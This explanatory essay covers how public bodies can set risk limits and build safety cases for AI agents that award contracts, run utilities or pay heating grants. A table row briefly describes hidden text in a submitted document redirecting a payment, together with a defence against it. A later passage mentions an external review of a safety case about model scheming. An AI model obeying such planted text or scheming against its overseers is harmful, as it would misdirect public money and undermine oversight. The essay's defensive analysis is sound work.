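If 50 agencies each accept a 1 per cent yearly chance of a serious failure, and their faults are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39 per cent. Over ten years it is more than 99 per cent. Nobody chose this combined risk, even though each agency's choice may have been reasonable. To keep the combined risk at 1 per cent a year, each agency would have to keep its own yearly risk below about 1 in 5,000.

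Now suppose all 50 agencies use the same model, and each agency's entire 1 per cent annual chance of failure comes from a fault in that model. The agencies still average one failure every two years between them. The chance of any failure in a year falls to 1 per cent, but when a failure happens, all 50 agencies fail together and none can take over another's work. An agency that tightens its own procedures still can't repair the fault in a model it bought.

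Splitting the agencies evenly between two models with independent faults would cut the chance of all 50 failing together from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. It would also nearly double the chance of at least 25 failing, from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 50. A government might well accept this trade-off, since the 25 agencies still working could help the others.

Models from different companies may not choose independently. Sun and colleagues found that models' risk attitudes fell in a narrow range, and *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* reports that newer models increasingly choose by calculating expected value. Fifty such agents might all pick the same cheap supplier without any of them malfunctioning, making that supplier a shared point of failure. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that a few models may come to make decisions that millions of people used to make separately, and they point to sudden crashes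 in markets where automated traders dominate.

No agency can manage this risk alone. A central body would need to know which agencies use which models and suppliers, divide a national allowance of risk among them, and keep them from all installing an update on the same day.

### Limits that rest on guesses

The ministry's example rule allows no contract with more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing over €10 million. Suppose the agent calculates that a supplier has a 1-in-2,000 chance of collapse, so the contract passes. But there is also a 5 per cent chance that the agent has misread the company's accounts, and in that case the real figure is 1 in 50. The overall chance is then

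0.95 × 1/2,000 + 0.05 × 1/50 = 0.0015, or about 1 in 680

and the contract should fail. Two-thirds of the risk comes from the possibility that the estimate is wrong, which the estimate itself leaves out.

Errors in estimating risk matter more when an agent chooses among many bids. Suppose the limit is a 1-in-1,000 chance of collapse, and 20 firms bid, each with a true chance of 1 in 500. If the agent underestimates the risk by half or more in one case in ten, there is an 88 per cent chance that it wrongly passes at least one firm. An agent that searches hard for cheap bids within the limit tends to find the ones whose risk it has underestimated.

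Expected value depends just as much on the estimated chance of collapse. Bid B beats Bid A on average only if that chance is below 1 in 52, or about 1.9 per cent. If the evidence narrows the chance only to between 0.5 and 3 per cent, the calculation can't show which bid is better.

One response is the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires precautions whenever serious harm can't be ruled out. Buchak lists the standard criticisms, including that the principle is vague about what counts as serious harm and doesn't account for the harm that precautions can do. The ministry can't rule out a disaster whether it accepts Bid B or keeps the old boilers for another winter. It would do better to have the agent report a range, apply the limit to the pessimistic end, and pass the case to a person when the range spans the limit. For large contracts, someone other than the agent should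 produce the range, because an agent that has misread the accounts may also report too narrow a range.

### When the law leaves the trade-off open

A law might require a water company to provide a reliable and affordable supply while protecting the river. It probably won't specify how much the company should spend, or how low it may let the river fall, to prevent a day without water. Legislatures often leave such questions open on purpose, because members who would never agree on how to weigh these goals against each other can still agree on the law's general wording. Officials can then work out the balance case by case.

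Software can't leave open how much risk is acceptable, because every action it takes implies a value for the alternatives. Suppose a controller does not spend €30,000 on extra pumping that would remove a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 households losing water for a day. The pumping would prevent an average of ten household-days of lost supply, so the decision implies a value of less than €3,000 per household-day. If nobody set that figure, it came from a programmer's default or from the model's training.

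The amount of risk a language model accepts may also change from one case to the next. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* measured how small changes to the prompt affected the guaranteed sum a model would accept in place of a gamble, using two kinds of realistic scenario. In the open-ended kind, a low result was just a lower quantity, such as less revenue, and the prompt didn't say how bad that was. The sum shifted by 0.15 to 0.24 on a normalised scale in these scenarios. It shifted by only 0.01 to 0.06 when a result below a stated threshold triggered a specific consequence, such as a bridge closing. In a scenario about agricultural policy, most of the instability came from adding an instruction to maximise a particular quantity.

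The researchers tentatively suggest that when a prompt doesn't settle whether to maximise or hold back, the model decides afresh each time. They tested only three cases of each kind in this comparison. If the pattern holds, an agent that works directly from the wording of a vague law could treat two similar villages differently because their requests used different words.

The company could instead calculate the exchange rates that the controller's past choices imply, publish them, and ask the regulator or legislature to approve a range. The controller would act on its own within that range and leave other decisions to a person. The software will use some exchange rate whether or not the company publishes it. Some politicians will still dislike publication, because a figure for a day without water is much easier to attack than the word "reliable".

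### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

Even a government with agreed values and perfect estimates would have trouble writing a rule that works for every size of risk. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate this in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. You are dying, and you hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and lowering the probability by 0.1 per cent. Each swap seems worth taking. But after 50,000 swaps, your ticket promises 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

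Any rule for such choices must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Reckless:** for any guaranteed benefit, and any probability however tiny, the rule prefers that tiny chance of some sufficiently enormous benefit.
- **Timid:** at some point the rule refuses a very slightly lower probability of a benefit, however much larger the benefit becomes.
- **Non-transitive:** the rule can rank B above A and C above B without ranking C above A.

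"Reckless" has a narrower meaning here than it usually does with public money. A rule is reckless if it ranks a ticket with almost no chance of winning above a much safer one whenever the prize is large enough. If a rule isn't timid, a large enough prize always makes a small cut in the probability of winning worthwhile. Repeating such cuts produces a series of tickets, each better than the one before, whose probability of winning gets as close to zero as you like. If the rule is also transitive, it must rank the last ticket above the first, which makes it reckless.

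The result applies to losses too. A system following a reckless rule for losses would accept a certain terrible outcome to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently worse one. A system following a timid rule would refuse to make a possible disaster far smaller if that made it very slightly more likely.

Most of the rules a designer might choose are reckless, timid or non-transitive. Maximising expected value is reckless unless there is a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Constant absolute risk aversion limits the value of gains but not the badness of losses, so it is timid about gains and reckless about losses. An agent following it would pay a great deal to avoid a minute chance of a large loss. Ignoring every chance below one in a million is timid, and it also fails when small risks accumulate, because 1,000 decisions that each carry a 1-in-2-million risk add up to a risk of about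 1 in 2,000. A non-transitive purchasing agent could pay a fee to swap contract A for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to get A back.

The paradox hardly matters for ordinary contracts because their stakes are limited. Even a 1-in-a-billion chance of a €1 trillion loss adds only €1,000 to the expected loss. It becomes a practical problem if an agent can consider ever larger disasters, because a large enough one would outweigh any real need, such as reconnecting a city after a storm. Capping the losses the agent counts at €1 trillion would prevent this, but the agent would then have no reason to stop a €1 trillion disaster from becoming a €10 trillion one.

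The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) replies that people can reasonably set decision theory aside when it leads to paradox. Someone facing the devil can stop after three swaps without a theory of why three was right. A designer can apply part of this answer by limiting the formula to a chosen range of stakes and having the agent stop and ask for help outside that range. The limits will be somewhat arbitrary, but using the formula without any would be more dangerous.

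### Can public deliberation set the risk appetite?

A panel of residents could help decide whose attitude to risk counts, how to spread harm and how much weight to give a day without water, but their answers would depend heavily on how officials ask. Clatterbuck and colleagues find that people's choices between hypothetical lotteries change with the size of the prizes, the probabilities and the context, and often don't predict what they do in real life. People's general descriptions of their own attitude to risk are more reliable, but too coarse to put straight into a formula.

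The ministry could offer a menu of results instead. For 400 boiler contracts with independent failures, the panel might choose between:

- always taking Bid A, which saves €400 million with almost no failures
- taking Bid B for 50 contracts, which saves €424 million on average, with a 39 per cent chance of at least one midwinter collapse
- always taking Bid B, which saves €592 million on average, with about four collapses

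People can debate four groups of cold children more easily than a risk coefficient. But the panel still can't speak for future residents, and a majority may vote for savings whose risks fall on a minority. The panel's answer is also only as reliable as the estimates behind the options. If the failures share a cause, the last option might lead to no collapses or to 400.

### Separate limits for each kind of harm

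A ministry can avoid putting a price in euros on deaths by setting separate limits for financial losses, injuries and days without service. The benchmark results suggest that models may follow stated thresholds more consistently than open-ended goals. Limits can also change which design is chosen. In an example in *Admissibility Alignment* (2026), an agent that always acted alone earned a higher average reward than one that escalated uncertain cases. But the first agent exceeded the declared limits on tail risk, so it was rejected in favour of the second.

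Risk limits can conflict. If a storm is approaching and the reservoir is full, a controller may have to either flood some homes or risk the dam failing. It then needs an order of priority among its limits, which is itself a trade-off. Limits also provide no way to choose among the options that satisfy them. An agent that only has to keep the chance of disaster below 1 in 1,000 will accept 0.9 in 1,000 instead of 0.1 to save one euro, unless its objective also counts the remaining risk. Limits therefore work best as a supplement to an explicit weighing of harms and expenses.

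### Preferring actions that someone can undo

When nobody knows the probabilities, a reversible action allows time to learn. The ministry could let the agent award 20 boiler contracts, wait a winter, and then decide about the other 380. This limits the possible loss but provides only limited evidence about rare failures. The chance of no supplier collapsing that winter is 82 per cent if each has a 1 per cent chance of collapse, and still 36 per cent if each has a 5 per cent chance.

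Waiting also harms people if the old boilers fail. And a series of reversible steps can add up to a change that nobody can reverse in time. A controller that releases 2 per cent of a reservoir's remaining water each day can stop on any day, but after 50 days without rain, 64 per cent of the water is gone. The agent should therefore judge reversibility over the whole plan, and treat doing nothing as an action that may be hard to undo.

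### Which decisions should people keep?

The difficulties above suggest a fairly short list of decisions to leave to people: cases where two limits conflict, where the estimate is too uncertain to apply a limit, where the law leaves a new trade-off open, or where the stakes fall outside the range the designers planned for. The advantage of leaving these decisions to people is that the public can question whoever makes them. As Clatterbuck and colleagues point out, voters can remove a president who takes more risks than they like, and other elected bodies can intervene. But people won't resolve the paradox of tiny probabilities any better than a formula does, and their own attitudes to risk are often inconsistent.

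A person asked to approve a system's action must also have a real chance to decide. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. The system detected something ahead 5.6 seconds before the collision but alerted the driver only 0.2 seconds before it, and the driver was the only party to face criminal charges. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe this case and warn that developers may be tempted to escape liability by asking users to approve an agent's plans at the last second. A ministry could do the same by asking a junior official to approve a €50 million contract ten minutes before the deadline. A power failure can spread within seconds, so people have to choose beforehand which districts the controller may disconnect and in what order.

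## What must be shown before such a system is deployed?

Suppose a city council wants an AI agent to pay emergency heating grants. About 6,000 households apply each winter, and the average grant is €300. The agent would read each application, compare the household's income with tax records and pay up to €500. The council needs an assurance case before switching the agent on. Engineers call this a safety case when the claim is about safety. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire.

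### Four questions about a grant-paying agent

According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), safety engineers have to settle four questions: what the system is, how good it has to be, how its criticality should affect the way people build it, and how much to trust it.

The system here includes the language model, the payment program, the tax records, the caseworkers who take difficult cases and the people who apply. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself, because the hazards depend on where the software runs.

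How good the agent has to be is for the council to decide. Suppose it sets three limits:

- fewer than 1 in 100 grants go to households that aren't eligible
- no single fault costs more than €50,000
- no eligible household waits more than five working days

The parts that prevent a large loss need the strongest evidence. The council therefore puts the spending limits in a separate payment program that engineers can check line by line. It gives the model only work in which one mistake costs at most €500.

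To decide whether to trust the agent, the council needs to judge how safe the agent is and how confident it can be in that answer. Bloomfield and Rushby add that decision-makers should ask how much harm could happen before they noticed that approving the system was a mistake.

### The case on one page

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) offers a general top claim that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. The council could adapt this to claim that the agent will pay heating grants of up to €500 to eligible households in the city, within the council's three limits, as long as the model, the grant rules and the data sources stay the same.

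| Hazard | Argument | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays households that aren't eligible | It does so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases | 300 recent applications, all decided correctly | Applicants may forge documents once they know software reads them |
| One fault repeats across many payments | The payment program stops at €25,000 a day, and staff check one payment in five | Attempts to exceed the cap in a test system | Staff may not recognise the error |
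| Eligible households get nothing | The agent can't refuse anyone and must either pay or pass the case to a caseworker | Waiting times in a trial | The agent may pass on more cases than staff can handle |
| Hidden text in a document redirects a payment | The program pays only into the bank account in the tax records | Testers' attempts to redirect payments | A thief may change the account in the tax records first |
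| The money runs out in January | The program releases the budget monthly and holds back a reserve | Calculations using the coldest winters on record | Fuel prices may also rise |

In the second row, for example, if a fault made every payment wrong, staff would see it at the first daily check, after a loss of at most €25,000. A fault that affected one payment a day would cost up to €500 a day, and staff would have a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrong payment within 14 days, after a loss of up to €7,000. Both losses are under the €50,000 limit, but these estimates hold only if staff can recognise a wrong payment.

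Bloomfield and Rushby call a recorded doubt a defeater. To finish the case, the council must either refute each defeater with evidence or openly accept it as a remaining risk. It could refute the doubt about stolen accounts by delaying payment whenever an account has changed in the past month, but it may have to accept the doubt about fuel prices.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) also recommends that each step of the argument be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. The table doesn't yet meet that standard, because controlling these five hazards keeps the agent within its limits only if there are no others. The council therefore needs separate evidence that its list is complete. It could ask caseworkers, applicants and fraud investigators how they expect the agent to go wrong.

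Missed hazards cause disasters more often than one might expect. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. They trace failures instead to requirements that didn't deal with a hazard, as in the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, where the designers had not properly dealt with a fault in a single sensor.

### Who benefits, and who bears the risk?

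An agent can meet all three limits and still treat some people badly. Suppose 6,000 households each used to wait three days for a decision. The agent now pays 5,400 of them immediately, but the other 600 have no digital payslips and wait five days for a caseworker. The average wait falls to half a day and nobody waits longer than the limit, yet 600 households wait two days longer than before.

Habli and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of York, designed their Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument to bring such problems into the case. It has four linked parts:

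- An ethics argument, which claims that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy fall fairly on everyone affected. It rules out arrangements in which some people only bear risk and get no benefit.
- A system argument, which covers the hazards of the whole service, including what happens outside its normal operating conditions.
- An argument about any model that developers trained for this particular task.
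- An argument about any general-purpose model underneath, such as a language model the council has bought.

The parts have to connect, so that a hazard in the outside world leads to a measurable requirement for the software. Habli and colleagues illustrate this with a system that learned to recommend drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in dose can harm patients. The first version recommended large changes in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers then added a penalty to the training objective for sudden changes in dose, and the figure fell to 8 per cent.

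The council can't retrain a language model it has bought. The supplier's own tests might show that the model resists manipulation, but they don't cover the city's grant rules, so the council would have to collect its own evidence of how the model applies them.

### Can an assurance case become paperwork?

The official who writes the safety case may already have promised savings from the system. That official also chooses the tests, decides which doubts to record and has every reason to stop looking for problems once the results are favourable. Feakins, Habli and Morgan call the result "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan drew attention to this danger. Habli and colleagues also concede that little robust evidence shows safety cases make industries safer, and that organisations adopt them mostly because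 the idea seems sensible.

Some critics would prefer to drop safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses Greenblatt's view that safety cases for advanced AI have bad effects on people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The paper replies that a proper case does collect evidence, from the start of design until the system is retired, and that the trouble comes from writing it after the system is finished. Aeroplanes, for example, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because test planes don't crash.

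Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy is to have someone write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe, and to have reviewers ask how well each piece of evidence fits the opposite claim. Suppose the agent decides all 50 test applications correctly. The chance of that result is 95 per cent if its true error rate is 1 in 1,000, and still 61 per cent if the rate is 1 in 100, so the test barely distinguishes a very good agent from a mediocre one. If it decides all 500 of 500 applications correctly, the chances are 61 per cent and 0.7 per cent, which is much stronger evidence for the lower error rate.

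These replies describe how to write a good safety case, but they can't make an organisation want to write one. Outside review helps more. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which six people spent about one day a week for three months on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for one of its models. They found substantial problems, including that the case never defined the "severe harm" it was meant to rule out. The review took about four person-months, which a ministry could easily afford for an agent that awards €50 million contracts. A council could also check whether writing the case changed the design, which here should have meant removing the agent's power to refuse applicants.

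### How much can testing prove?

The arithmetic of audit samples also applies to test results. If the trials are independent, the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably consistent with n clean trials is the one that gives such a record a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

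| Claim | Clean record needed | What that means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 grants are wrong | 300 decisions | About six working days of applications |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 boiler suppliers collapse | 3,000 contracts | More than seven times the ministry's 400 schools |
| Fewer than 1 in a million grant decisions cause a disaster | 3 million decisions | 500 winters |
| Less than one outage in ten years | 30 years | 30 years at one plant |

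A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the first claim would then need about 470 decisions. Even with a clean record, the failure rate could be as high as the bound, though it may be lower.

The trials also have to be representative of the conditions the system will face. A water company could try to collect 30 years of evidence in one year by running the same controller at 30 reservoirs. If the year was dry, the company would learn almost nothing about how the controller handles floods. If a single storm hit all 30 sites, the company would still have evidence from only one storm.

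A supplier can also get a clean record by luck if it tests enough versions. An agent that is wrong 1 per cent of the time has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without an error. If the supplier tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes and can be submitted is about 39 per cent. The case should therefore report every version tested, including the ones that failed.

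Aviation engineers support their most demanding reliability claims with a detailed understanding of how the software works, as well as testing. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, which would take about 340,000 years of failure-free operation to show by testing alone. Nobody understands a language model in that much detail, so developers depend on random tests and simulated attacks, which Bloomfield and Rushby say give very low confidence.

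The best way around this problem is often to make the disaster impossible, or at least make it depend on something simpler than the model. Bloomfield and Rushby compare two arguments that a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb. One is that its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. The other is that the core has enough but is very unlikely to form the necessary arrangement. The first is much stronger. Similarly, if the payment program stops at €25,000, the council needs good evidence about that program rather than three million trials to show that its agent won't lose €10 million in a day. Runtime assurance applies the same approach to a reservoir.

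This approach doesn't work for harms that no simple program can recognise, such as the weak finances behind Bid B, so the ministry still has to judge whether the agent reads accounts well.

### What happens when the model changes?

Strictly speaking, each new version of the model is a new system, so its record starts at zero. If the council wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions are wrong, it needs 3,000 decisions without an error. At 50 decisions a day, that takes 60 working days, or about three months. If the supplier changes the model every two months, the council will never collect enough evidence about any version.

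Small software changes can be disastrous. *Lessons from External Review* cites Knight Capital's faulty installation and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a routine security update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Changes to the agent's instructions, tools or data sources can matter as much as a new model.

The council can recover some of the lost evidence. It should require the supplier to keep the version fixed until the council agrees to a change, and it should run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 past applications. If their decisions differ on 40, caseworkers only have to judge those 40 to learn whether the new version is better. This comparison misses mistakes that both versions make, and past applications won't contain new kinds of fraud. The evidence about the payment program remains valid after the update as long as nobody changes that program.

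The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommended that every case give a justified period of validity. They also wanted DeepMind's case to explain what behaviour would invalidate it. The council might suspend the heating agent after any change by the supplier, any change in the grant rules, or two wrong payments in one week's sample.

### Simulation, parallel running and staged authority

A simulator can test an agent on three million decisions overnight and include storms that nobody has seen for a century. But it tests the agent only on the conditions its designers included. If they left out forged payslips, three million decisions without a failure are no evidence that the agent handles forgery correctly. The 3/n bound applies only to the failure rate in the simulator, and someone has to argue separately that real conditions are similar enough to the simulated ones. Simulation is therefore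 more useful for finding failures than for proving that they are rare.

In parallel running, the agent decides on real applications while people make the payments. This gives realistic evidence without putting money at risk. When the agent and a caseworker disagree, a third person should judge who was right, since caseworkers also make mistakes. But fraudsters have no reason to target an agent that pays nobody, so parallel running provides little evidence of how well it resists them.

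Comparing the system's choices with people's decisions is less informative when a decision affects what happens next. If the agent would have chosen Bid B but officials signed Bid A, nobody learns whether Bid B's supplier would have stayed in business. If an automated reservoir controller would have opened a valve an hour before the operators did, the water level is no longer what it would have been under the controller, and the comparison gradually becomes less useful.

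The council can then increase the agent's authority in stages, so that the amount at risk grows only as the evidence does:

| Clean decisions so far | Upper bound on error rate | What the agent does next | Average loss at that error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown | Decides 300 cases in parallel | €0 |
| 300 | 1% | Makes 700 payments of up to €100 | Up to €700 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Makes 2,000 payments of up to €500 | Up to €3,000 |
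| 3,000 | 0.1% | Runs for a whole winter, making 6,000 payments | Up to €3,000 |

This plan requires someone to check every decision in the first three stages. It also uses results from €100 payments to judge whether the agent can handle €500 ones, which may be a mistake if larger claims are more complicated or attract more fraud. The council should decide beforehand which errors would move the agent back a stage, because people will depend on it by the third stage.

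Staged deployment is harder for infrastructure. A utility can let an AI controller run a reservoir two metres below its usual maximum, then one metre below, but years of success at those levels provide little evidence of how the controller would handle a storm when the reservoir is full. Contracts pose a similar problem, since a ministry can't arrange a small-scale version of a boiler supplier's bankruptcy to see how the agent copes.

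### What EU law requires

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Developers must assess and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the system must allow human oversight. These duties have not started yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

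High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to datalawgy's *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. This later date matters for systems already in use when the rules begin.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk. The guidelines aren't binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

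The council's agent would be high-risk because the draft covers systems that assess eligibility for, grant, reduce or reclaim benefits that help people get essential services such as energy. Having a caseworker approve each payment wouldn't change the classification. Splitting the agent into smaller ones wouldn't change it either, since the draft treats components that work together for a high-risk purpose as one system. A tool like Robodebt would also be high-risk if it used AI, though a program that only divides by 26 may not count as AI.

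An infrastructure system is high-risk only if it is a safety component and its user is an organisation that the member state has officially identified as critical. The Omnibus narrowed "safety component" to systems that their provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. This excludes systems meant solely for automation, efficiency or better performance.

The Commission's draft reading of "high-risk" can leave out the system that most needs scrutiny. Suppose a utility uses one AI system to run a reservoir at the lowest cost and another to stop it overflowing. On this reading, the second is probably high-risk and the first probably isn't, although the first moves the water. The Commission takes a similar view of an AI system that forecasts imbalances on a grid. It accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability but doesn't consider the link to harm direct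 enough.

The examples for electricity are also hard to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load or shutdowns, but not if it flags them for an operator to check, because then it merely enriches the operator's decision. A utility could describe many tools either way.

### Does the law cover contracts and budgets?

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include awarding contracts or allocating budgets, and the Commission treats the list as exhaustive. The draft also excludes from the benefits category any system that assesses only companies' claims for reimbursement. A ministry could therefore let the boiler agent choose between Bid A and Bid B without meeting the high-risk requirements, even with €50 million at stake. If the software that pays heating grants to households paid them to companies instead, the requirements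 would probably no longer apply.

The omission follows from the Act's purpose, which is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A bad deal for taxpayers doesn't necessarily threaten any of those. Procurement and budget law still apply, but lawmakers wrote most of those rules for human officials. The Act also doesn't govern how the United Arab Emirates or Albania uses AI at home, though Albania would have to adopt it on joining the EU.

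### What the United States requires

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, sets the rules for US federal agencies. It calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. It presumes that AI is high-impact when used for safety-critical functions of dams and electricity grids, or for decisions on requests for important federal benefits. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, unless they grant a waiver.

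Contract award and budget allocation aren't on the list of presumed high-impact uses, though an agency could decide that a particular system meets the general definition of high-impact. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it wouldn't have applied to Michigan's unemployment system and doesn't apply to private utilities.

The US standards institute NIST is writing voluntary guidance for utilities. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note dated 7 April, sets out the plan. The guidance, a "profile" of NIST's general framework for managing AI risk, is meant to help operators choose precautions and tell suppliers what they need. It will cover testing, predictable behaviour, and ways for a system to fail safely or lose performance gradually. The examples include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks within tested limits, and systems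 that alert a supervisor when conditions get worse.

The profile is still at an early stage. NIST's *Concept Note* says the institute invited utilities and suppliers to join a discussion group in April, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* says it is also revising the general framework on which the profile will build. NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* page listed no draft among its projects when it was updated on 30 September 2026. The concept note gives no numerical limits on failure, so a utility that wants to deploy a controller this winter has to set its own.
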